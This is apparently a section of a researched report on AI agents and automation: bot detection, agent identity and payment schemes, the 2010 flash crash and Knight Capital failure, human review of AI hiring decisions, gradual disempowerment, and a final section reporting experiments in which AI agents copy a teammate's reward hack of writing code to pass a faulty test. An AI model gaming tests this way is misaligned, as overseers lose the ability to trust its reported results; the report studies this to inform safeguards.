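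Some visits are partly human. Lee and Elmore's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* describes sessions that pass from a person to an agent and back, such as when someone browses a shop and then has an assistant handle the checkout. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) adds people who have their browser summarise the news, people who use screen readers and employees whose company routes all its traffic through a proxy. A detector trained on ordinary mouse movements and keystrokes may classify all these visits as automated.

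The detector can't identify an agent's purpose. One of Cloudflare's examples is a fan who automates a ticket purchase because sales open at night, and a tout's software sends much the same requests. If enough fans automate their purchases, tickets will sell out before others can buy them by hand, and those fans will have to use agents too. This would be defensive adoption even if the seller excluded every tout.

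Shops may also have commercial reasons to keep agents out, since an agent doesn't look at advertisements or buy on impulse. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent passed itself off as an ordinary browser. Perplexity argued that a customer's agent should have the same rights as the customer. A shop with many competitors will probably find it harder to refuse agents than Amazon does.

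### Who gets blocked

In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) sent automated browsers to the home pages of the 10,000 most popular websites. About 15% of the sites blocked a version of Chromium that runs without a visible window, and about 7% blocked each of the three other set-ups. Osmonbekov misreports these results as researchers at the University of Bamberg finding block rates of 7–15% "simply from detection systems misfiring on real traffic". The study included no human visitors, and the detectors correctly identified the browsers as automated, so the 7–15% does not apply to human traffic.

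The blocks affected an honest use of bots, the automated browsers that researchers use to study privacy and security on the web. Sites that refuse these browsers drop out of the results. Gundelach and colleagues examined 81 such studies and found that 83% didn't discuss blocking. Blocking also skews the sample, because refusal rates differ between networks. 37% of the sites on Cloudflare's network refused the browsers in at least one set-up, compared with 26% on Akamai's and 5% on Google's.

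Websites most often blocked bots that identified themselves. The researchers returned to the sites that had refused only the windowless browser, this time disguising it as an ordinary one. Of the 784 sites that responded, 75% let it in. Website owners have good reasons to turn away declared bots, and ad exchanges would have benefited from doing so more often. But if a small disguise can get an honest bot into sites that would otherwise block it, honest operators will be tempted to disguise their bots too.

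The rate at which detectors mistake people for bots remains unknown, but even a low rate can matter. If a website receives a million page requests, 425,000 of them from people, and its detector blocks 1% of human requests and 90% of automated ones, it turns away 4,250 human requests and 517,500 automated ones. An owner who checked a sample of the blocked requests would find that over 99% came from bots, and might conclude that the detector was nearly perfect. But the same few people could be blocked every time, such as those with unusual browsers or assistive software, and they can't easily complain through a website they can't open.

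### When detection spending cancels out

Website owners spend more on detecting bots, and bot operators spend more on avoiding detection. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models a similar contest in cybersecurity between an attacker trying to break in and a defender trying to stop them. The same reasoning applies to bots if "breaking in" means getting past the detector.

Let q₀ be the attacker's chance of success before either side invests in AI, and q the chance afterwards. The attacker's investment multiplies the strength of the attack by h. The defender's investment is d, each unit of which has an effectiveness δ, and s measures how much the defender can see. The odds of success are then

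q/(1 − q) = q₀/(1 − q₀) × h/(1 + δds)

The spending cancels out exactly when h equals 1 + δds, because q then equals q₀. Suppose one bot in five got through at the start.

| Situation | h | δds | Bots that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody invests | 1 | 0 | 20% |
| Only the bots' operator invests | 2 | 0 | 33% |
| The website matches it | 2 | 1 | 20% |
| The website spends three times as much on detection | 2 | 3 | 11% |
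| The operator learns to evade two-thirds of that detection | 2 | 1 | 20% |

In the third row, the two sides' spending offsets, leaving both where they began. The website still can't stop spending, because a third of the bots would then get through. The fourth row shows a real improvement, so detection spending isn't always offset. The last row shows how that improvement can disappear. In Bono's model, the attacker's investment both strengthens attacks and makes the defender's investment less effective. Up to a point, more detection also makes evasion more profitable, because there is more detection to undermine.

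What a defender can see matters especially when it has many places to protect. In the model's harshest case, a defender with N places has to divide its attention, so each gets s/N. If a share γ of what it learns in one place also helps in the others, each place effectively has

(s/N) × (1 + γ(N − 1))

With ten places and no sharing, each has a tenth of s. At γ = 0.5 each has 55%, and with full sharing each has all of it. This is a large part of the case for network-level blocking, as it was for large email providers. The result strictly covers only the places that one defender protects. Bono argues that it extends to separate organisations, but doesn't derive this, and expects them to share too little because each gets only part of the benefit.

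Bono also argues that organisations spend too much on their own protection, because attackers who find one target well defended move on to another. This fits fraudsters looking for somewhere to open fake accounts better than it fits AI crawlers. A crawler built to collect every page on the web would visit both of two small sites anyway, so when one of them installs Anubis, the other is probably no worse off.

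Shared detection makes many websites depend on the same provider. Gundelach and colleagues found that Cloudflare's network accounted for 40% of the internet addresses they could trace for the million most popular websites. An error in Cloudflare's detector can shut a visitor out of a large part of the web at once.

### Signatures, payments and proof of a person

Three alternatives are meant to make a visitor's origin or conduct matter more than its appearance. The simplest is a signed identity for agents, in which the operator publishes a cryptographic key and the agent signs each request with the matching secret key. The website can then check that a visitor claiming to be ChatGPT's agent really is, much as a mail provider uses DKIM to check a sender's domain. Operators can also build up a track record, because others can't sign in their name. OpenAI's agent signs its requests, and Cloudflare,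 Akamai and Amazon's cloud service can check such signatures. This support makes signed identity the most advanced of the three, though it doesn't show how much traffic is signed.

A signature shows who runs an agent, but not whether the agent is buying one ticket or a thousand, or on whose behalf. Small operators and new ones also start without a reputation.

Payment per crawl lets a website charge bots for each page. Cloudflare began testing this with selected customers in July 2025 and has since opened a waitlist for a broader service that charges for pages or data and settles in stablecoins, digital tokens pegged to a currency. The waitlist is some evidence that sellers are interested, but not that crawler operators will pay. At a tenth of a cent per page, the software project with ten million pages could charge a crawler's operator $10,000 for all of them. The operator would probably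 skip most of the pages, which would solve the project's problem just as well.

Unlike a proof-of-work puzzle, a payment compensates the site for its costs. Charging also makes more sense for crawlers than it did for email, because a publisher may know who runs a crawler and still want to be paid for its articles. But a crawler that can pass for a person reads for free, so how well charging works depends on how well the site can detect crawlers.

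The third alternative is proof that a person, or at least somebody accountable, is behind a visit. In the privacy-preserving version, an issuer checks the visitor once and signs a batch of digital tokens without seeing their serial numbers, as if signing through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The visitor later hands a token to a website, which can verify the signature but can't learn who received the token, even with the issuer's help. Since 2022, Apple's devices have supported a version that verifies the device. TechSpot (2026) reports that Cloudflare and browser makers are now working on a reusable proof called PACT, which is meant to show whether a visitor, human or not, should be welcome.

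Such tokens can limit how many requests an agent makes without identifying anyone, as Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) proposes. If everyone gets 100 tokens a day for a ticket site, a fan can spend them by hand or give them to an agent, but a tout needs tokens from 10,000 people to make a million requests a day. Some people would sell theirs, as CAPTCHA solvers sold their time. At a dollar for a day's supply, each request would cost the tout a cent, ten times the price of the cheapest CAPTCHA solution in 2010, while honest fans would pay nothing.

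People lose privacy mainly through what they have to show the issuer. PC Gamer's *Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot* quotes a warning that once the infrastructure exists, "what gets proven can expand". Websites might begin by asking for proof of an ordinary device and end up requiring a Google account or an iris scan, such as those taken by the company World. Even perfectly anonymous tokens could exclude everyone who lacks the right phone or documents, or who doesn't want to hand over biometric data. Several competing issuers would help, but a website that accepts many issuers is only as well protected as the least careful of them allows.

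### Agents on both sides

*The Coasean Singularity?*, by the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), makes the optimistic case for agents. The title refers to Ronald Coase, who used the cost of making deals to explain much of how economies are organised. This includes the cost of finding a partner, negotiating and checking that both sides keep their word. AI agents could greatly reduce these costs. A buyer's agent can compare hundreds of offers that no person would have the patience to read, and a seller's agent can answer each enquiry immediately. Cheaper communication and identity checks could also make new kinds of markets practical.

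They also warn of congestion, because contact that takes the sender almost no effort or money can overwhelm the recipient. They consider it an open empirical question whether agents make people better off overall.

Suppose 100 households each need a plumber and ask three for a quote. At ten minutes per quote, the plumbers spend 50 hours writing 300 quotes. If the households use agents to ask 30 plumbers each, the plumbers face 3,000 requests and 500 hours of work for the same 100 jobs. If the plumbers' own agents can write quotes for a cent each, all 3,000 cost $30, and households may get better prices and plumbers who are free on the right day. The plumbers adopt agents defensively, but nearly everyone is better off because comparing more offers is useful.

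The result depends on whether an agent can do the whole task. If a plumber has to look under the sink before naming a price, software can't answer the 3,000 requests, and the plumbers will start ignoring most of them. Households will then have their agents ask even more plumbers to be sure of a reply. A small fee for each visit or a limit on how many visits a household can request would stop this.

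## Whether people can still oversee machine-to-machine decisions, from 2010

If a household's agent hires a plumber through the plumber's agent, neither person may hear of the deal until the software has made it. They can still cancel, because no work happens until the plumber arrives. Many automated decisions are harder to undo. People lose oversight when decisions come too fast for anyone to step in, when there are too many to check, or when the reviewer simply agrees with the machine. Hiring more reviewers doesn't solve the problem of speed, and a stop button doesn't help if the reviewer sees no reason to press it.

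### The flash crash

By 2010, competition for speed had removed people from most individual trades on American markets. On the afternoon of 6 May that year, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The index then regained much of the loss. Staff of two US regulators, the SEC for securities and the CFTC for futures, reconstructed what happened. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of their report.

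Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m., the standing offers to buy the E-mini, an electronically traded future on the S&P 500, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that also considered price and time, and had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This sale took about 20 minutes.

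The program treated heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. If other firms traded 100,000 contracts in a minute, it would sell 9,000 in the next. If those firms then passed the same contracts back and forth until the volume reached 200,000, it would sell 18,000, although no new buyer had appeared. Something similar happened on 6 May, when high-frequency traders bought some of the first contracts and soon began to resell them. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they traded nearly 140,000 contracts while reducing their holdings by only about 2,000, and the program sold faster as the volume rose. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell by 1.7% in that time, and offers to buy dropped below 1% of their morning level.

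At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's software automatically stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

Many individual shares kept falling, partly because other machines had stopped. Trading firms had set their systems to pause after extreme price movements so that staff could assess the situation. Staff had to work out whether the data were wrong and whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and some feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. Some firms went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few of their usual shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Many others withdrew from the market. Orders from ordinary investors were then filled at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to trade at, as low as one cent and as high as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made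 at least 60% away from the 2:40 price.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) uses confidential records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. The 16 accounts classed as high-frequency traders managed their holdings much as they had on the earlier days, so the paper concludes that these firms didn't cause the crash. But the firms made it worse by taking the last few contracts at each price before slower traders could.

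In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Bart Yueshen describes research he did with Albert Menkveld that points to the links between markets. Trading on price gaps between markets normally lets a seller in one reach buyers in all of them, but it broke down just before the crash. The mutual fund company sold most of its contracts in the minutes afterwards and lost an estimated $98.6 million to $229.8 million by doing so. Yueshen thinks the true cause remains unknown. One suspect is the trader Navinder Singh Sarao. US prosecutors charged him in 2015 with fraud and manipulation that included placing large E-mini orders he planned to cancel, according to Encyclopedia.pub.

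### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A firm can lose control of its own software even when its staff have much longer to react. Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. The regulator's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), describes how the firm lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012.

In the days before, Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent customers' orders to exchanges, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once activated an old function. Knight had stopped using that function in 2003 without deleting it, and in 2005 had moved the code that signaled when an order was complete. When 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, the old function started up and kept sending orders long after it had bought or sold enough. In 45 minutes, Knight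 made over 4 million unintended trades, leaving it with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own.

Before the market opened, a system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the error, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. At the average rate, the trades passed that limit in about a second. Trading continued because the limit wasn't connected to the software that sent orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or give automatic warnings, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

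Knight also had no procedure for such an emergency, so its engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

### Control exercised in advance

People cannot approve millions of trades one at a time, but they can decide beforehand what the software must not do. A pre-trade limit blocks an order that would break a rule, such as a maximum total position. If Knight had set an automatic limit of $100 million, it would have reached that limit in about 40 seconds at the average rate its position grew. It would have lost around $7 million if losses grew in proportion to the position.

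Such limits work only if somebody connects them to the right system. The SEC had adopted a rule requiring them in November 2010, and the whole rule had been in force for eight months when Knight failed. Knight's chief executive had signed an annual certification, but the SEC found it defective. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was much smaller than the trading loss, which already gave every other firm a strong reason to check its limits.

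A trading halt gives people time to think. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 didn't trigger the older market-wide halts. Five weeks later, the SEC approved new halts for the shares in the S&P 500. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes on all American markets. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, urged regulators to require short pauses like its own in every market. Kirilenko and colleagues also favour short pauses, followed by an auction to restart trading so that firms don't race to be first again.

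The evidence that trading halts work is encouraging but limited. The E-mini recovered straight after its five-second pause, but prices had fallen so far that buyers might have returned anyway. Halts also need coordination. When the exchange paused the E-mini, everyone stopped together, whereas the trading firms that paused separately left the others with fewer buyers and sellers. On 24 August 2015, the prices of many exchange-traded funds diverged from the value of the shares they held, despite the new rules. A fund is hard to price when trading in some of the shares it holds has stopped.

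Off switches are simpler, but somebody has to decide when to use them. Knight already had an automatic shutdown, triggered by losses, for some of one trading group's strategies, but it didn't cover the servers that failed. Stopping software doesn't undo what it has already done, and Knight still had to get rid of billions of dollars of shares. Outsiders also have no good way to measure how often these controls work, because a limit that blocks a bad order rarely makes the news.

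### How long a reviewer has

Even when decisions are slower, there can be too many for a person to review. The table shows how much time one person would have for each decision, using cases from hiring, software, websites and trading. The recruiter has ten vacancies with 291 applications each, which was the average per hire at employers using Ashby in early 2026. The website is the example in which a bot detector blocks more than half of one million page requests.

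| Decisions to check | Time available | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| 45 findings from one AI scan of curl | 6 hours | 8 minutes |
| 2,910 job applications | 30 hours | 37 seconds |
| 521,750 blocked page requests | 6 hours | 0.04 seconds |
| 4 million trades by Knight | 45 minutes | 0.0007 seconds |

Stenberg's team often needs hours to judge a single security report, so even eight minutes is too short for the hard ones.

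Reviewers can check a random sample instead. If a system gets a share p of its decisions wrong, a sample of n decisions contains at least one mistake with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

A random sample of 100 decisions has a 99% chance of including at least one mistake if one decision in 20 is wrong, a 63% chance if one in 100 is, and only a 10% chance if one in 1,000 is. An employer who checks 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds no mistakes can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the decisions are wrong. The same 300 checks are enough whether the software has made 30,000 decisions or 30 million.

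Sampling is much worse at finding mistakes that affect a small group. Suppose one applicant in 100 uses a résumé layout that the software can't read, and the software rejects all of these applicants. A random sample of 100 applicants has a 37% chance of including none of them. If it includes one, the reviewer sees only a single odd rejection. Checking a separate sample of people with that layout would reveal the problem, but somebody would have to suspect it first. Sampling also doesn't help people outside the sample, and it usually happens too late to prevent a loss like Knight's.

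All of this assumes that reviewers recognise the machine's mistakes. If they accept nine in ten of them, a system that is wrong 5% of the time appears to be wrong 0.5% of the time.

### When the reviewer agrees with the machine

Most employers that use AI in hiring keep a person involved. In a 2024 survey cited in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. Wilson and colleagues tested how useful this review is when the AI is biased.

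Participants recruited online had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, all with similar qualifications. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so anyone who avoided that candidate had to favour one group. Each participant made one choice without advice and three with recommendations from a simulated AI. When its bias was "moderate", the AI preferred white candidates at the same rates as real language models had, or reversed those rates. After exclusions, the results cover 528 people and 1,526 choices for 16 occupations. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

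| AI advice | AI favoured white candidates | People favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% |

People were even-handed when they chose alone, but when the AI made recommendations, they copied its bias almost exactly, in whichever direction it went. They resisted slightly only when the bias was total. Participants who called the recommendations poor still followed them to some extent. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand seemed to shift some choices by about 13%, but the individual comparisons weren't statistically significant.

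The experiment probably overstates how easily a bad recommendation gets through. The candidates were about equally good, so following the AI didn't lead to a worse hire, and any advice could act as a tie-breaker. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so nobody had to reject an obvious mistake. Most participants had little or no experience of hiring. But real recruiters also face many close choices under time pressure, and a reviewer who sees one case at a time can't tell that the software always breaks ties the same way. If a screening model has self-preference, a reviewer who follows its recommendations will pass on that bias too.

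Other studies show that deference to AI varies. According to Wilson and colleagues, earlier results are inconsistent on whether people reduce or amplify an AI's bias. In one hiring experiment they cite, by Peng and colleagues (2022), some models reduced the bias in people's decisions while others increased it. They also cite evidence that people over-rely on AI less often when a task is easy. Curl's maintainers, who understood the code and could test it, rejected the few incorrect findings from their AI scan. Oversight looks most realistic where a reviewer has independent evidence and enough time to use it. Employers could help by having reviewers judge a few candidates before seeing the AI's advice.

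### What the law demands

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based "solely" on automated processing. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, another law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

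A recruiter who approves every recommendation could seem to remove the decision from the scope of this rule. European regulators therefore say in their guidance that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and that a token gesture isn't enough. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further and ruled that a credit agency's automated score is itself a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a score that employers nearly always follow, though the case wasn't about hiring.

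The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include software that filters job applications. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them, stop them and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties were originally due to apply to hiring systems from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed 2 December 2027 as the new date. The oversight requirement is sensible, but the Act sets no minimum time per case, and awareness of bias may not protect a reviewer who has 37 seconds per application.

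In the United States, the best-known case relies on discrimination law instead of a right to human review. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). In 2024 the court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers who used its software. In June 2026 a federal judge, without deciding whether the software discriminated, ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law because the company is headquartered there, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports.

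Making suppliers liable could improve oversight, because a supplier can look for patterns across many employers' decisions, while a recruiter sees only a few of those decisions.

### Losing control without choosing to

Law and good design may not be enough to preserve human oversight if it makes a firm uncompetitive. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through such competitive pressure, even if no AI seizes power and nobody decides to hand it over.

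"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) argues that economies, governments and culture mostly serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and these systems also depend on human work. A government that needs its citizens' labour and taxes has a reason to keep them reasonably content. If AI does the work more cheaply, that reason weakens, and people have less money and bargaining power to steer with. Firms that insist on strict human oversight fall behind those that delegate more to AI. Companies that gain from this shift can then use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes it harder to reverse.

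Suppose having a person review an automated insurance decision costs the insurer $5 per claim. Without review, mistakes cost customers an average of $8 per claim, but the insurer bears only $1 of this, through complaints. Dropping the review saves the insurer $4 per claim but leaves insurer and customers together $3 worse off. If customers compare prices and can't see error rates, an insurer that keeps reviewing loses business to those that don't. Its managers may then drop the review defensively, even if they would prefer a market in which every insurer kept it.

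Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat technology as the driving force and leave out how people respond. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. They describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although earlier technologies provoked political movements, conflict and changes of course. People may also act on their beliefs about AI well before the predicted harm arrives. Jedlička still expects that the anticipation of very advanced AI could itself cause serious social disruption.

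In the insurance example, opposition could be a law that makes insurers pay the whole $8, which would make reviewing the cheaper choice. The response to the flash crash also supports Jedlička, because regulators acted within weeks and applied the same halts to every firm, so no firm lost business by accepting them.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they argue that people might not manage to notice and coordinate once the pressures in the economy, politics and culture reinforce one another. Jedlička shows that opposition is likely, not that it would succeed. The trading halts also restored only limited control, since people set the boundaries but machines still make almost all the decisions inside them. What happened in trading supports the argument about competition well, but the step from there to a permanent loss of human influence remains a forecast.

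### Cheating that spreads between agents

Software can also pick up bad behaviour from other software while the people in charge see only that the work has passed its checks. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that a correct solution would fail. Agents could submit honest code or report the faulty test, but the rules forbade writing code specially to pass it. Doing so is a form of reward hacking, which means cheating to pass an automated check.

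Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. After seeing a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where submissions had no labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

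The agents were imitating the cheat rather than adopting it in self-defense, since they weren't competing for a limited number of places and a teammate's cheating did no harm to an honest agent. Vaid suggests that the accepted cheat gave agents both permission and a method that worked. Permission clearly mattered, because agents copied the same cheat less often when it was recorded as rejected. The method probably mattered too. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated.

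The results differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and the researcher planted the first cheat in most experiments. In the large networks, no agent cheated on a second problem. The experiments show how readily cheating can spread but do not measure how often it does in real use.

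Corrections worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. When an honest teammate warned against the cheat, 20% of agents still cheated if the record didn't mark it as accepted, compared with 82% if it did. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying only from 96% to 68%. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. A person who samples accepted work at the end of the day may find the first cheat, but by then hundreds of agents could have read it.
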